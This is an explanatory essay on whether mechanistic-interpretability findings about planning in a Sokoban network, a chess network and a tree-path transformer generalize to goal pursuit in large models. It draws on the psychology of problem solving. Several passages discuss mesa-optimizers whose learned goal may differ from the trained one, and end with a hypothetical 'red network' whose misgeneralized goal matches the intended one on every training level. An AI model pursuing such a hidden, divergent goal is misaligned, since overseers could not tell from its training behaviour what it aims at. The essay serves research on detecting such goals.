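# Do findings from toy puzzle tasks generalize to how large models pursue goals?

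## The argument from a puzzle-solving network to a large model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Large models are hard to examine this way, so researchers often start with small networks and small tasks. To study planning, they often use toy planning tasks, which are puzzles or games with a few fixed rules, such as a grid maze. Psychologists did much the same in the 1950s and 1960s, when they studied human thinking by watching people solve puzzles. Researchers in both fields need further argument to extend their findings from puzzles to large models or to human thinking in general.

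In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a small network that had learned the game by trial and error, and found its future box pushes stored in its internal state before it made them. Someone might conclude from this result that a frontier model, one of the most capable large models, also has a goal when it works as an agent on a programming job that takes hours, searches internally for ways to reach that goal, and carries a plan that researchers could in principle read before the model acts.

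The Sokoban research makes it tempting to generalize from a puzzle-solving network to a large model. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, conference slides on the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they aim to be able to tell whether a network is an optimizer and "what its true goal is". Whether the generalization is sound depends on several claims that are easy to conflate. Stating them separately requires vocabulary from psychology and interpretability.

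### States, operators and a goal test

Psychologists' vocabulary for problem solving comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, explains their theory with a river puzzle. Three men named Large, Medium and Small, who weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds, must all cross a river in a boat that holds at most 200 pounds.

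A solver needs an initial state (all three men and the boat on the near bank), operators that turn one state into another (sailing a permitted crew across), and a test for whether a state is the solution (all three men on the far bank). These make up a problem space. The weight limit allows four crews: Large alone, Medium alone, Small alone, or Medium with Small. The three men and the boat can each be on either bank, which gives sixteen arrangements. Only fourteen are reachable, because the boat never crosses empty. The shortest solution takes five crossings. Medium and Small go over, Small brings the boat back, Large goes over, Medium brings the boat back, and Medium and Small go over again.

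A nine-year-old girl whom VanLehn calls Cathy found this solution in about two minutes. Newell and Simon's theory divides problem solving into understanding, which turns the instructions into a problem space, and search, which finds a path through that space. The two often alternate, but Cathy seems to have finished understanding the puzzle within twenty seconds, asking only whether the boat could really hold just 200 pounds. VanLehn models the rest as search guided by two rules of thumb: get as many men across as possible, and get as much weight across as possible.

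A sixty-year-old man who heard the same words understood the problem differently from Cathy before either began to search for a solution. He treated it as arithmetic. The men weighed 400 pounds in total and the boat carried 200, so he answered at once that it would take two trips. When asked how the boat got back between trips, he supposed there must be a system of ropes or something. He arrived at a problem space like Cathy's only after the experimenter told him to assume that someone had to row the boat back.

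A Sokoban network receives every board in the same picture format and has been trained to handle that format. A frontier model receives a request in words, and much of its task is to work out what the situation is, which actions are allowed and what would count as finished. A finding about how a small network searches may not explain that part of the task.

VanLehn calls a puzzle like this one knowledge-lean because the instructions contain everything a person needs to know, apart from some common sense. In a knowledge-rich task, such as medical diagnosis, physics or computer programming, even the minimum knowledge needed would fill many pages. Most tasks people want AI agents to do are knowledge-rich. The label "knowledge-lean" also fits Sokoban less well when the solver is a network. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Sokoban network trained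 for two billion steps, whereas Cathy worked from a few sentences. The network is therefore more like an experienced specialist in one narrow task than a newcomer to a puzzle.

### Activations, probes, interventions and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input on the way to its output. A researcher can record all of them, but needs further analysis to understand what thousands of raw numbers mean.

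A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the box on a certain square will move left. If the probe succeeds, the information is probably there, but the network may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads, and that a sufficiently powerful probe can score well by working out the answer itself. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a similar finding from research on human vision. Experimenters could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted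 how people categorised it.

To test for use, researchers make a causal intervention: they change an activation or a weight and see whether behaviour changes as their account predicts. In activation patching, a common version, they run the network on one input but replace chosen activations with those recorded on another input, and let the rest of the computation proceed. The measured effect is simply

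effect = score of the normal run − score of the patched run.

If certain activations store "push this box left", then overwriting them with "push this box up" should make the network push the box up. Even a clear result can show that a part matters but mislead us about what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only for a while. The difference arises because sudden silencing also upsets the circuits downstream.

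A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. In the standard small example, a language model reads "A B C A B" and predicts C using two attention heads, which are components that carry information between positions in a text. The first head adds to each position information about the item just before it, so the position of C carries information about B. The second head matches the second B to that information and retrieves C. Researchers call a circuit necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when activations from a corrupted input replace everything outside it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

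"Mechanism" is the general term for the parts of a network and their interactions that produce a given behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers use the term for different quantities, which they establish by different interventions. Two papers that each report a planning mechanism may therefore be reporting different kinds of things.

### Five premises

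The argument from the puzzle to the large model can now run as follows.

1. Network N solves task T by mechanism M.
2. M is part of pursuing a goal, beyond choosing moves.
3. M survives changes in how the task is presented.
4. The large model contains M, or something that does the same job.
5. The situations in which the large model acts resemble T in the respects on which M depends.

If all five hold, there is good reason to think that the large model pursues goals by means of M or an equivalent.

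Good scores on the puzzle only weakly support premise 1, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different computations. The Sokoban network solved more levels when researchers gave it extra steps of computation before its first move. A reader who commented on *Pacing Outside the Box* asked whether the extra time went into planning or just into more elaborate processing of the current picture. The improved scores are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network.

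Premise 2 introduces the word "goal". A satellite navigation unit searches for a route and stores a plan, but the driver enters the destination, and nobody supposes that the unit wants to arrive. A mechanism that picks box pushes might be similar. To find out, one would have to know where the target comes from and how the behaviour changes when the target moves or conflicts with something else. No agreed test exists. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language-model agent in a grid maze and found "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems".

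Recolouring the squares of a Sokoban board, or describing the board in words, changes the input completely but leaves the puzzle the same. A mechanism that works only on one kind of picture cannot be shared by the small network and a model that receives its tasks as text, so the argument needs premise 3 and separate evidence for it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports tests on attention heads in which researchers could decode the relevant information, show that the behaviour depended on the head, and repair the behaviour on the same prompt. These results did not guarantee that the head's computation would carry over cleanly to a different prompt.

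Premise 4 generalizes from one network to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies doing this even between two language models, and finds that the field has no clear principles for it. The Sokoban network differs from a large language model much more than two language models differ from each other. It has 1.28 million parameters, while GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards, has 124 million. Since no one expects to find identical parts in such different systems, the premise has to allow for "something that does the same job". But any agent that reliably brings about distant outcomes does the job of planning in some loose sense, which would make premise 4 true of every capable agent and uninformative about all of them. The premise therefore needs a description of the job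 that could turn out false, for instance that the model represents later actions before it takes them and that altering the representation alters those actions.

Premise 5 requires an agent's work to resemble Sokoban only in the respects that M depends on. The Sokoban network builds its plans partly backward from the targets. VanLehn notes that a solver can work backward only when the solution state is specific and the operators are reversible. A request to make a program easier to maintain doesn't specify such a state. VanLehn's example of an ill-defined problem is drawing a pretty picture, where the person may not know what the finished state is until the drawing is half done. M may also depend on how much the agent can see. Arghal and colleagues chose a maze that their agent could see in full, partly because language-model agents, including frontier models, did poorly when they could see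 only part of the maze. Agents at work seldom see everything relevant to their task.

The argument requires all five premises to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. They are not independent, because a mechanism found in very different networks probably also persists when the puzzle is presented differently, and this raises the figure somewhat. If any premise is false, this puzzle cannot settle whether large models have goals or plans, and researchers have to look inside the large models themselves.

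### Three strengths of conclusion

Many conclusions that people draw from a toy planning task need far fewer than five premises. The most modest conclusions claim only that something can happen. One example is enough to prove that training can produce a network that plans, so that claim needs only premise 1. The claim that training can produce a network with a goal of its own also needs premise 2. Taufeeque and colleagues draw this second conclusion outright, answering "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. A mesa-optimizer is a network that, as a result of training, itself optimizes for some goal, which may differ from the one the training rewarded. A single sound case would matter a good deal to anyone who doubted that ordinary training could produce such a network.

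"This method of study works" is a claim about tools. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues presented their work on the Sokoban network as a first step towards detecting mesa-optimizers automatically, understanding their goals and modifying them. Researchers can use the small network to check their tools' results against a game whose rules they know completely. The large model need not contain M, but the tools must work on it too, and their success may depend on some convenient feature of the small network. One major convenience is that the Sokoban network's internal state is a stack of grids in the shape of the board, so it stores a planned push at the square where the push will happen, whereas a language model that reads text has no such built-in map.

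Of the three conclusions, only "large models do this" needs all five premises, and the Sokoban researchers do not assert it. Taufeeque and colleagues write that it is "unresolved" whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. A sentence like "neural networks learn to plan" can express any of the three conclusions, and a reader can easily accept it as the modest one and later rely on it as the strong one.

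### The same inference about people

Psychologists made a version of this argument before AI researchers did, reasoning from how people solve puzzles to how people think in general. They had a strong case for their version of premise 1. VanLehn reports that by the 1970s, models in Newell and Simon's style could account for people's moves on puzzles, their spoken comments, the pauses between moves and even their eye movements.

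Newell and Simon's theory already extended beyond puzzles, because they found one puzzle-solving method, means-ends analysis, in all aspects of life. A solver using this method picks out an important difference between the present state and the goal, then looks for an operator that would reduce it. Their everyday example is a parent taking a child to nursery school: the parent needs the car to cover the distance, the car needs a new battery, the repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone. Anderson's 1993 article *Problem Solving and Learning* reports that some researchers, Newell among them, regard all higher-level cognition as problem solving. A more cautious footnote in the same article describes the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, as one of several "toy" tasks that remain useful for explaining basic concepts and studying them in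 relative isolation.

The gap between those two statements is wide, and psychologists had decades to find out how much of it they could close. They reworded puzzles while keeping the structure fixed, which tests premise 3. They also argued over whether laboratory tasks represent anything outside the laboratory, which is premise 5, and from the late 1970s many of them turned to studying expertise. Hu and colleagues set a precedent for using another science's record in this way. They describe how neuroscientists first explained the brain's representation of objects by pointing to single cells that respond to faces, and later had to consider what many cells encode together. They argue that interpretability research on image networks then followed a remarkably similar path.

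The research on people is more useful for some of the five premises than for others. Interpretability researchers are better placed than psychologists were on premise 1, because psychologists could never overwrite Cathy's plan and watch what she did next. They are much worse placed on premise 4. Someone who solves the river puzzle in a laboratory uses the same brain to plan a house move, so psychologists could almost take premise 4 for granted. Nothing comparable connects a network that has only processed pictures of a grid with a model trained on text. The research on people is most useful for premises 3 and 5. If new wording or a new setting changes how the same person approaches a problem, then a claim that two unrelated networks approach their problems in the same way needs strong evidence of its own.

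## How researchers show that a network plans

Premise 1 is that a particular network solves a particular task by a particular mechanism. The Sokoban network is the best test of this because researchers have studied the same design since 2019, first its behaviour, then its activations, and then its weights. Others have found look-ahead in a network that plays chess, and a path-finding algorithm in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

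### What behaviour can establish

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). The version that later researchers studied most, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Guez and colleagues trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it learned from rewards without any built-in model of what its moves would do to the board.

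Many definitions of planning require looking ahead with a model of the environment, which would rule out a model-free network. Guez and colleagues thought this too strict, since a network might learn to reproduce a planner's choices almost perfectly. They took a "behaviourist" approach and tested for three abilities that a planner should have: handling new layouts, learning from relatively little data, and performing better with more time to compute before acting. DRC(3,3) showed all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of test levels, while a network with an architecture designed for path planning solved 56 per cent.

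A high score is weak evidence that a network plans. In the same comparison, a ResNet, a standard design from image recognition, solved 96 per cent of the levels. Either network might have planned, or might have learned very many rules of thumb that usually produce a planner's moves. The benefit from thinking time is better evidence, because a fixed rule of thumb shouldn't improve when the board stays the same. However, more elaborate processing of the picture could also produce that benefit.

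### Reading a plan and rewriting it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) replaced the behavioural criteria with three conditions on a network's internal processes. They say a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained their own DRC(3,3) network and tested each condition separately.

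To test for plan formation, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each probe received the activations for only one square and had 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to compute the answer itself. Probes that received the raw board instead did far worse. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets.

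The evidence for evaluation is weaker because it is mainly examples. In some levels the arrows first traced an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network fifteen extra passes through its layers, the decoded plans grew steadily more accurate. This helps answer the question behaviour left open, because it shows the network uses at least some of its thinking time to improve a representation of its future moves.

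To test whether the patterns found by the probe influence the network's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long route. The network normally took the short one. They then altered its activations, adding the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. In the third layer, this sent the player the long way in 98.8 per cent of 200 levels, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns of the same size. It sent a box the long way in 80.6 per cent of another 200 levels, compared with 4.1 per cent for random patterns. The effect on the box was much weaker in the first layer, at 56.2 per cent compared with 31.5 per cent for random patterns.

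These were simple levels made for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on levels from the hardest standard set. They scored their probes by F1, a measure that combines how many of a probe's predictions are right with how many of the true cases it finds. Their results separate what a probe can read from what the network uses:

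| What the probe predicts | F1 score (out of 100) | Interventions that changed the move as intended, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

A probe could identify the next box fairly well, yet editing that information almost never changed the network's behaviour. Only edits to the box directions had a strong effect, and their average success rate was still below half, partly because the network tended not to make pushes that would obviously trap a box. When Taufeeque and colleagues counted an intervention as successful if it could produce any alternative push that avoided such a trap, the rate rose to 82.5 per cent.

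In ordinary play, the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. The plans decoded at the start of these circles were unusually poor, with an F1 score of 51 against 68 at comparable moments, but they improved faster than usual during the circling. Forcing the player to take six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. The player therefore seems to circle mostly to gain computation before an irreversible push, though some circles may be accidents.

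### How the plan grows

In their study of *path channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel in the network directly instead of using probes. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, which are grids of numbers in the shape of the board. In 20 of the 96 channels, a high number at a square means that a box on that square will later move in one fixed direction. Ten channels do the same for the player's steps, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight indicate the next move, and 21 showed no pattern that the researchers could label.

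Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while others cover moves from about ten to fifty steps ahead, so the network can store two plans for one square. If one box must cross the square to the right and another must later cross it downwards, a long-term channel stores the downward push until the first box has passed.

The network extends its plans using kernels, small tables of weights that make a square's new value depend on its neighbours' values. It applies the same kernels everywhere on the board. In a "push right" channel, a forward kernel copies a high value one square to the right, because a box pushed right arrives there and may need another push. A backward kernel copies a high value one square to the left, because the box may have come from there. Other kernels handle turns by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's. The kernels therefore encode where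 each push puts a box, which is part of what a model of the game would contain.

A small example with simplified numbers shows the process. In a row of five squares, a box is on square 1 and the target is on square 5. Below the box is a free square, 6, and below that is a wall, 7. The example assumes that the player has room to stand wherever a push requires. The player can solve the level by pushing the box right, while pushing it down leads to a dead end at the wall.

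| Step | "Push right" on squares 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | "Push down" on squares 1, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, −2 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, −1, −2 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, −1, −2 |

At the start, the network's first stage detects the box and the target. It marks both possible pushes on the box's square and a push to the right on square 4, next to the target. In step 1 the forward kernel fills square 2 and the backward kernel fills square 3, so the two halves of the route meet. The forward kernel would also add a 1 to square 5 from square 4, but the target's −1 cancels it.

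Meanwhile, the downward path has reached square 6. In step 2 it hits the wall, which contributes −3, so the sum is 1 − 3 = −2. The backward kernel then passes this negative value back towards the box, lowering square 6 to 1 − 2 = −1 and then the downward push on the box's own square to 1 − 1 = 0. The push to the right stays at 1. Reading the "push right" channel from the box onwards gives the plan of four pushes.

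The real network uses fractional values and spreads each direction over several channels. It also has a mechanism for choosing between paths. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so a small difference between them soon grows large. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Normally one route faded within a couple of moves, but when they set the connections between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

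### Testing the account

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network by removing its memory of its plan. Before each move, they cleared what a group of channels had stored and let the network recompute those values from the current board. Clearing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, and clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Clearing only 37 path channels, chosen at random to match the size of the other group, still cut it by 41.3 per cent. Long-range planning therefore depends mainly on the path channels, though the others also contribute.

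The researchers then changed channel values in 10,000 situations to make the network choose a different move. Changing the box and player channels together worked 88.1 per cent of the time, on a lenient count in which any alternative move will do. Changing only the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, and changing only the player channels worked 53.2 per cent. The earlier probe for the player's direction had reached only 20.7 per cent on the same kind of count, apparently because it mixed the relevant channels with others that correlated with them. A failed intervention is therefore poor evidence that a network does not use some information, because the researchers may have changed the wrong thing.

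A separate experiment supported the account of pruning. The researchers found moments when a planned push weakened sharply just after the value at a neighbouring square had turned negative, and they made that value positive. This prevented the weakening 85.1 per cent of the time in the long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent of the time in the short-term channels, perhaps because negative values in the short-term channels are also used in the competition between directions.

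Researchers who understand a network's weights should also be able to repair its failures. Taufeeque and colleagues did this for a network trained on 10×10 boards. On much larger boards, its plans faded before the two halves could meet. They strengthened the kernels that update and maintain the plan, and the network then solved a 40×40 level. The main text of their paper gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports the success at 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. They also had to replace the network's last stage, which accepts only 10×10 boards, with a small substitute.

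The network usually takes the shorter of two routes. According to the kernel account, it does so only because the shorter route connects first, not because it compares their lengths. In the most telling test of this account, Taufeeque and colleagues inserted two unfinished routes into the network's state, one of 13 pushes and one of 7, each two squares short of completion. The network took the longer one, which few people would have predicted from its normal play. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one still two, the network took the shorter one.

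Researchers disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues saw a resemblance to bidirectional search, in which a solver works from both ends at once. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues defined search more strictly, as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this, since they could not find a stored value for each plan. The later work on the weights brings the two views closer. It shows that rival paths exist side by side and that their strengths determine which one the network follows, but those strengths partly reflect which path connected first and how strongly the kernels carry it. There is good evidence that the network stores, revises and follows a plan, but not that it works out what each plan is worth and picks the best.

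Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the main analysis on four more networks trained from different random starting weights. An automatic labelling method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, along with similar extension kernels, and most of the networks showed the same competition between directions. This makes it unlikely that the mechanism was a fluke of one training run. But all five networks have the same architecture and play the same game, and the researchers can't say when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes which plan wins.

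### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban networks are small, and researchers train many of them to study them, whereas Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine built to win games. It normally combines a neural network with an external search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, with the search switched off, so that it reads a position once and proposes a move. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters and represents each of the 64 squares separately.

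Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not, reasoning that such puzzles are hard to solve by rules of thumb. In each puzzle the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. To test whether the choice of the first move depends on a representation of the third, they altered a piece on the board, recorded the resulting activations and patched them into the network's run on the original board, one square at a time.

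They measured the effect in log-odds. If the network gives the right move probability p, its log-odds are

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Patching the square where the third move would land, in the tenth layer, lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square lowered them by only 0.55 on average. A probe could also identify the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

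The information has to travel from the third move's square to the first move's square, and Jenner and colleagues found an attention head that often carries it. In more than a tenth of puzzles, setting a single number in that head to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect. This is strong causal evidence, but Jenner and colleagues say they can't describe precisely how the look-ahead works, and they did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

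Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, took up the second point. Damaging the network's representation of the squares in one line of play often made it choose another good line, which suggests that it represents both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was hard to decode. But the mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out mattered most when the opponent replied on the square the player had just moved to, typically by capturing the piece. In puzzles where all three moves went to different squares, patching any single head had little effect. Selecting hard puzzles had raised the share with such a reply from 47 to 83 per cent, so the head looks more important in that sample than it would in chess puzzles generally.

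A further result means that premise 1 has to be revised. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the full network played a different one. Many of the right moves were sacrifices that led to checkmate.

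When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, they found the usual signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move was still decodable, and interfering with it still lowered the probability of the right first move. The difference was in the last few layers, which increasingly favoured safe, quiet play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had lost. They don't know exactly how the preference for safe play works, but it clearly affects which move the network chooses. A network can therefore contain a planning mechanism that affects its output while something else decides the move. To claim that a network solves a task by a particular mechanism, researchers need evidence about when that mechanism determines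 the output.

### Finding a path through a tree

The third case is the simplest and the best understood. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. Each tree had 16 points, and every point except the root was linked to one parent. The network received a list of the links, the root and a goal, and had to write out the path from the root to the goal. It produced exactly the right path for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

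The network works backward from the goal. Suppose the links include A–B, B–C and C–G, and the goal is G. The first layer labels each point with its parent. The second layer looks up G and fetches C, the third looks up C and fetches B, and the fourth looks up B and fetches A. If the network is now at A, its next step towards G is B. Each layer after the first climbs one level, so a six-layer network can climb at most five.

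Brinkmann and colleagues checked this with causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. If a head really does nothing except fetch the point two levels above the goal, then its output from a different tree with the same point in that place should serve just as well. They made such swaps and computed

share of performance kept = (loss after the swap − loss of guessing) / (normal loss − loss of guessing),

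where loss measures prediction error. For paths of up to five links the share was close to 100 per cent. An ordinary patching experiment shows that a part matters, whereas this one shows that nothing else the part carries matters much for these paths.

For longer paths, the network also starts backward chains from other points in the tree, stores them at positions in the text that it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and joins the pieces. Scrambling these stored pieces made a large difference on long paths but none on short ones. As a fallback, the network favours next points that have children of their own, since a dead end is unlikely to lie on a long path. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only lists that ran from the bottom of the tree to the top, and they caution that their results do not show general reasoning ability in transformers. It is also debatable whether the task counts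 as planning, because there is only one path to find and the network doesn't have to weigh alternatives. Bush and colleagues regard it as a much simpler form of reasoning.

### Ranking the evidence

The three cases suggest an order for the kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Memorised solutions | Rules of thumb that imitate a planner |
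| Decoding | Absence of information about later moves | Information that the network never uses |
| Causal intervention | Unused information | How the part works, and whether it works the same way elsewhere |
| Account of the weights | A pattern that holds only for the inputs tested | The influence of parts that nobody has explained |

Evidence from weights ranks highest because the weights are the same for every input. An experiment on activations covers only the positions tested, while a kernel that extends a path to the right does so on every board. The account of the Sokoban network could therefore explain a failure that researchers had already observed on large boards and predict the network's odd choice of the longer route. Such a successful prediction is better support than a high intervention score, which researchers can partly obtain by adjusting the strength of the intervention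 until it works.

Evidence higher in this order does not make the evidence below it unnecessary. Someone who knew only the look-ahead mechanism in the chess network would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of puzzles. An account of the weights has to explain behaviour over a representative range of cases, including failures, and it is weaker the more the network's unlabelled parts contribute to that behaviour. By this standard, premise 1 holds for the tree network on paths of up to five links and largely holds for the Sokoban network. For the chess network, researchers have shown that look-ahead contributes to many moves in selected positions, but have not yet shown how.

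### What depends on the architecture

The Sokoban mechanism closely fits the network's design. The network's state has the shape of the board, so it can store a plan as marks on the relevant squares. The kernels reach only one square in each direction, so a plan has to grow step by step, but it grows faster because several layers hold copies of the same channel. The network applies the same kernels at every square, so a rule learned in one corner works across the board and on larger boards. This design suits Sokoban because what happens to a box depends on the squares around it.

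Performance figures suggest that the layout matters a lot. Guez and colleagues tested a network with the same number of layers and repeats as DRC(3,3) but an ordinary one-dimensional memory. It solved 74 per cent of levels, compared with 99 per cent for DRC(3,3). Nobody has worked out what algorithm, if any, that network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a plan representation influenced a ResNet's moves, but only one of their main findings carried over to it. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet and in a DRC network that plays a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

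The layout also helped the researchers decide where to look. Bush and colleagues looked for plans square by square because both the game and the network are laid out in squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the chess network would store a future move on the squares involved, because its final stage computes each move's score from just those squares. Both guesses were right, and they would have been much harder to make for a network without this layout.

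Some limits also come from the architecture. The tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues can climb only five levels because it has six layers and must finish climbing before it writes the next point. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses the same kind of task for a single-layer transformer that writes down each step and reads it back. This transformer can learn to trace the path from goal to root and then reverse it. A model that writes out intermediate steps can therefore use one layer repeatedly to do what the tree network needed several layers to do internally. A researcher who looked for one level per layer would miss this.

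## Planning a solution and pursuing a goal

The Sokoban network extends paths from the boxes and the targets until they meet, then follows the joined path. Premise 2 is that this kind of mechanism is part of pursuing a goal, not just of choosing moves. Sokoban is a poor test of that premise because the puzzle supplies both the goal and the way to check whether it has been reached.

A network could be excellent at finding paths to a goal without doing the other things that pursuing a goal usually involves. For example, a woman who decides to open a bakery keeps that aim when the first lease falls through. She chooses smaller aims, such as getting a loan, and drops them if they stop helping. She also weighs the bakery against other things she cares about, and may decide to stay closed on Sundays.

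### Goals that take shape during the work

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists the usual requirements for a well-structured problem. The problem should have a definite test for a solution, and a problem space that can represent every state, every move and everything the solver might learn along the way. If the solver acts on the outside world, the problem space should predict the effects with complete accuracy. All of this should take a practical amount of computation. Sokoban comes close to meeting all of these requirements.

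Designing a house meets almost none of these criteria. The client names some needs and a budget, but there is no definite test for whether a plan is right. Nobody could list in advance all the structures and materials an architect might consider, which for Simon included geodesic domes, ice and camel hides. In Simon's account, the architect works out the goal while designing. When choosing a heating system, the architect recalls how warm the rooms must be and how cold the winters get, and these become new requirements. An architect who starts with the facade will end up with a different house from one who starts with the floor plan. The architect also forgets some early requirements and may not notice that the finished design breaks them.

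Simon concluded that there is "no real boundary" between well-structured problems, such as puzzles, and ill-structured ones, such as designing a house. At any moment the architect is working on a small, well-structured problem, and memory keeps changing which problem that is. Chess is similar, because choosing a single move can be well structured, but over a whole game the opponent's replies keep redefining the problem. Simon therefore thought that a puzzle-solving program like those he and Newell had built could also handle design if it had a large memory that kept adding requirements and alternatives.

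If Simon was right, a path-finding mechanism could be one component of an agent with open-ended aims, which supports premise 2. But in this scheme the requirements that determine the aim come from memory, instructions and the world, not from the solver. Someone who understood the solver perfectly would therefore still not know which problem it would work on next.

### Two networks with the same planner

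We can understand how a network plans and still know little about its goal. Suppose two Sokoban networks have identical kernels for extending, joining and pruning paths. The "target network" starts its backward paths at squares with the ring-shaped mark of a target, while the "red network" starts them at anything red. In every training level, the targets are the only red objects, so the two networks make the same moves.

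Now take a row of seven squares with a wall at each end. The box is on square 4, the target is on square 7, and the player can get to either side of the box. Someone repaints the target green and puts a patch of red on the bare floor of square 1. In the simplified numbers used earlier, the networks start like this:

| Network | "Push right" on squares 4, 5, 6 | "Push left" on squares 4, 3, 2 | Path that survives |
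|---|---|---|---|
| Target network | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Right, to the green target |
| Red network | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | Left, to the red floor |

In each network, the kernels fill the gap between the two 1s, while the competing path hits a wall and fades. Both planners work perfectly, but only the target network solves the level.

On the training levels, nearly every test from the previous section would give the same result for both networks. Probes would read the same planned pushes, overwriting those pushes would change the same moves, and the kernels would have the same weights. The networks differ in their first stage, which decides where paths begin. Taufeeque and colleagues' claim to have found a mesa-optimizer therefore needs evidence about what that stage responds to, as well as evidence about the kernels. Repainting the boards would be an easy way to find out which of the two imaginary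 networks the real one resembles.

How a system responds to finding out that it has failed is better evidence about its goal than the route it first takes. A person who was trying to solve the level but mistook the red floor for a target would notice that the level didn't end when the box reached it, and would try something else. If the red network leaves the box there, it is hard to see how it could have been trying to solve the level and merely misidentified the targets.

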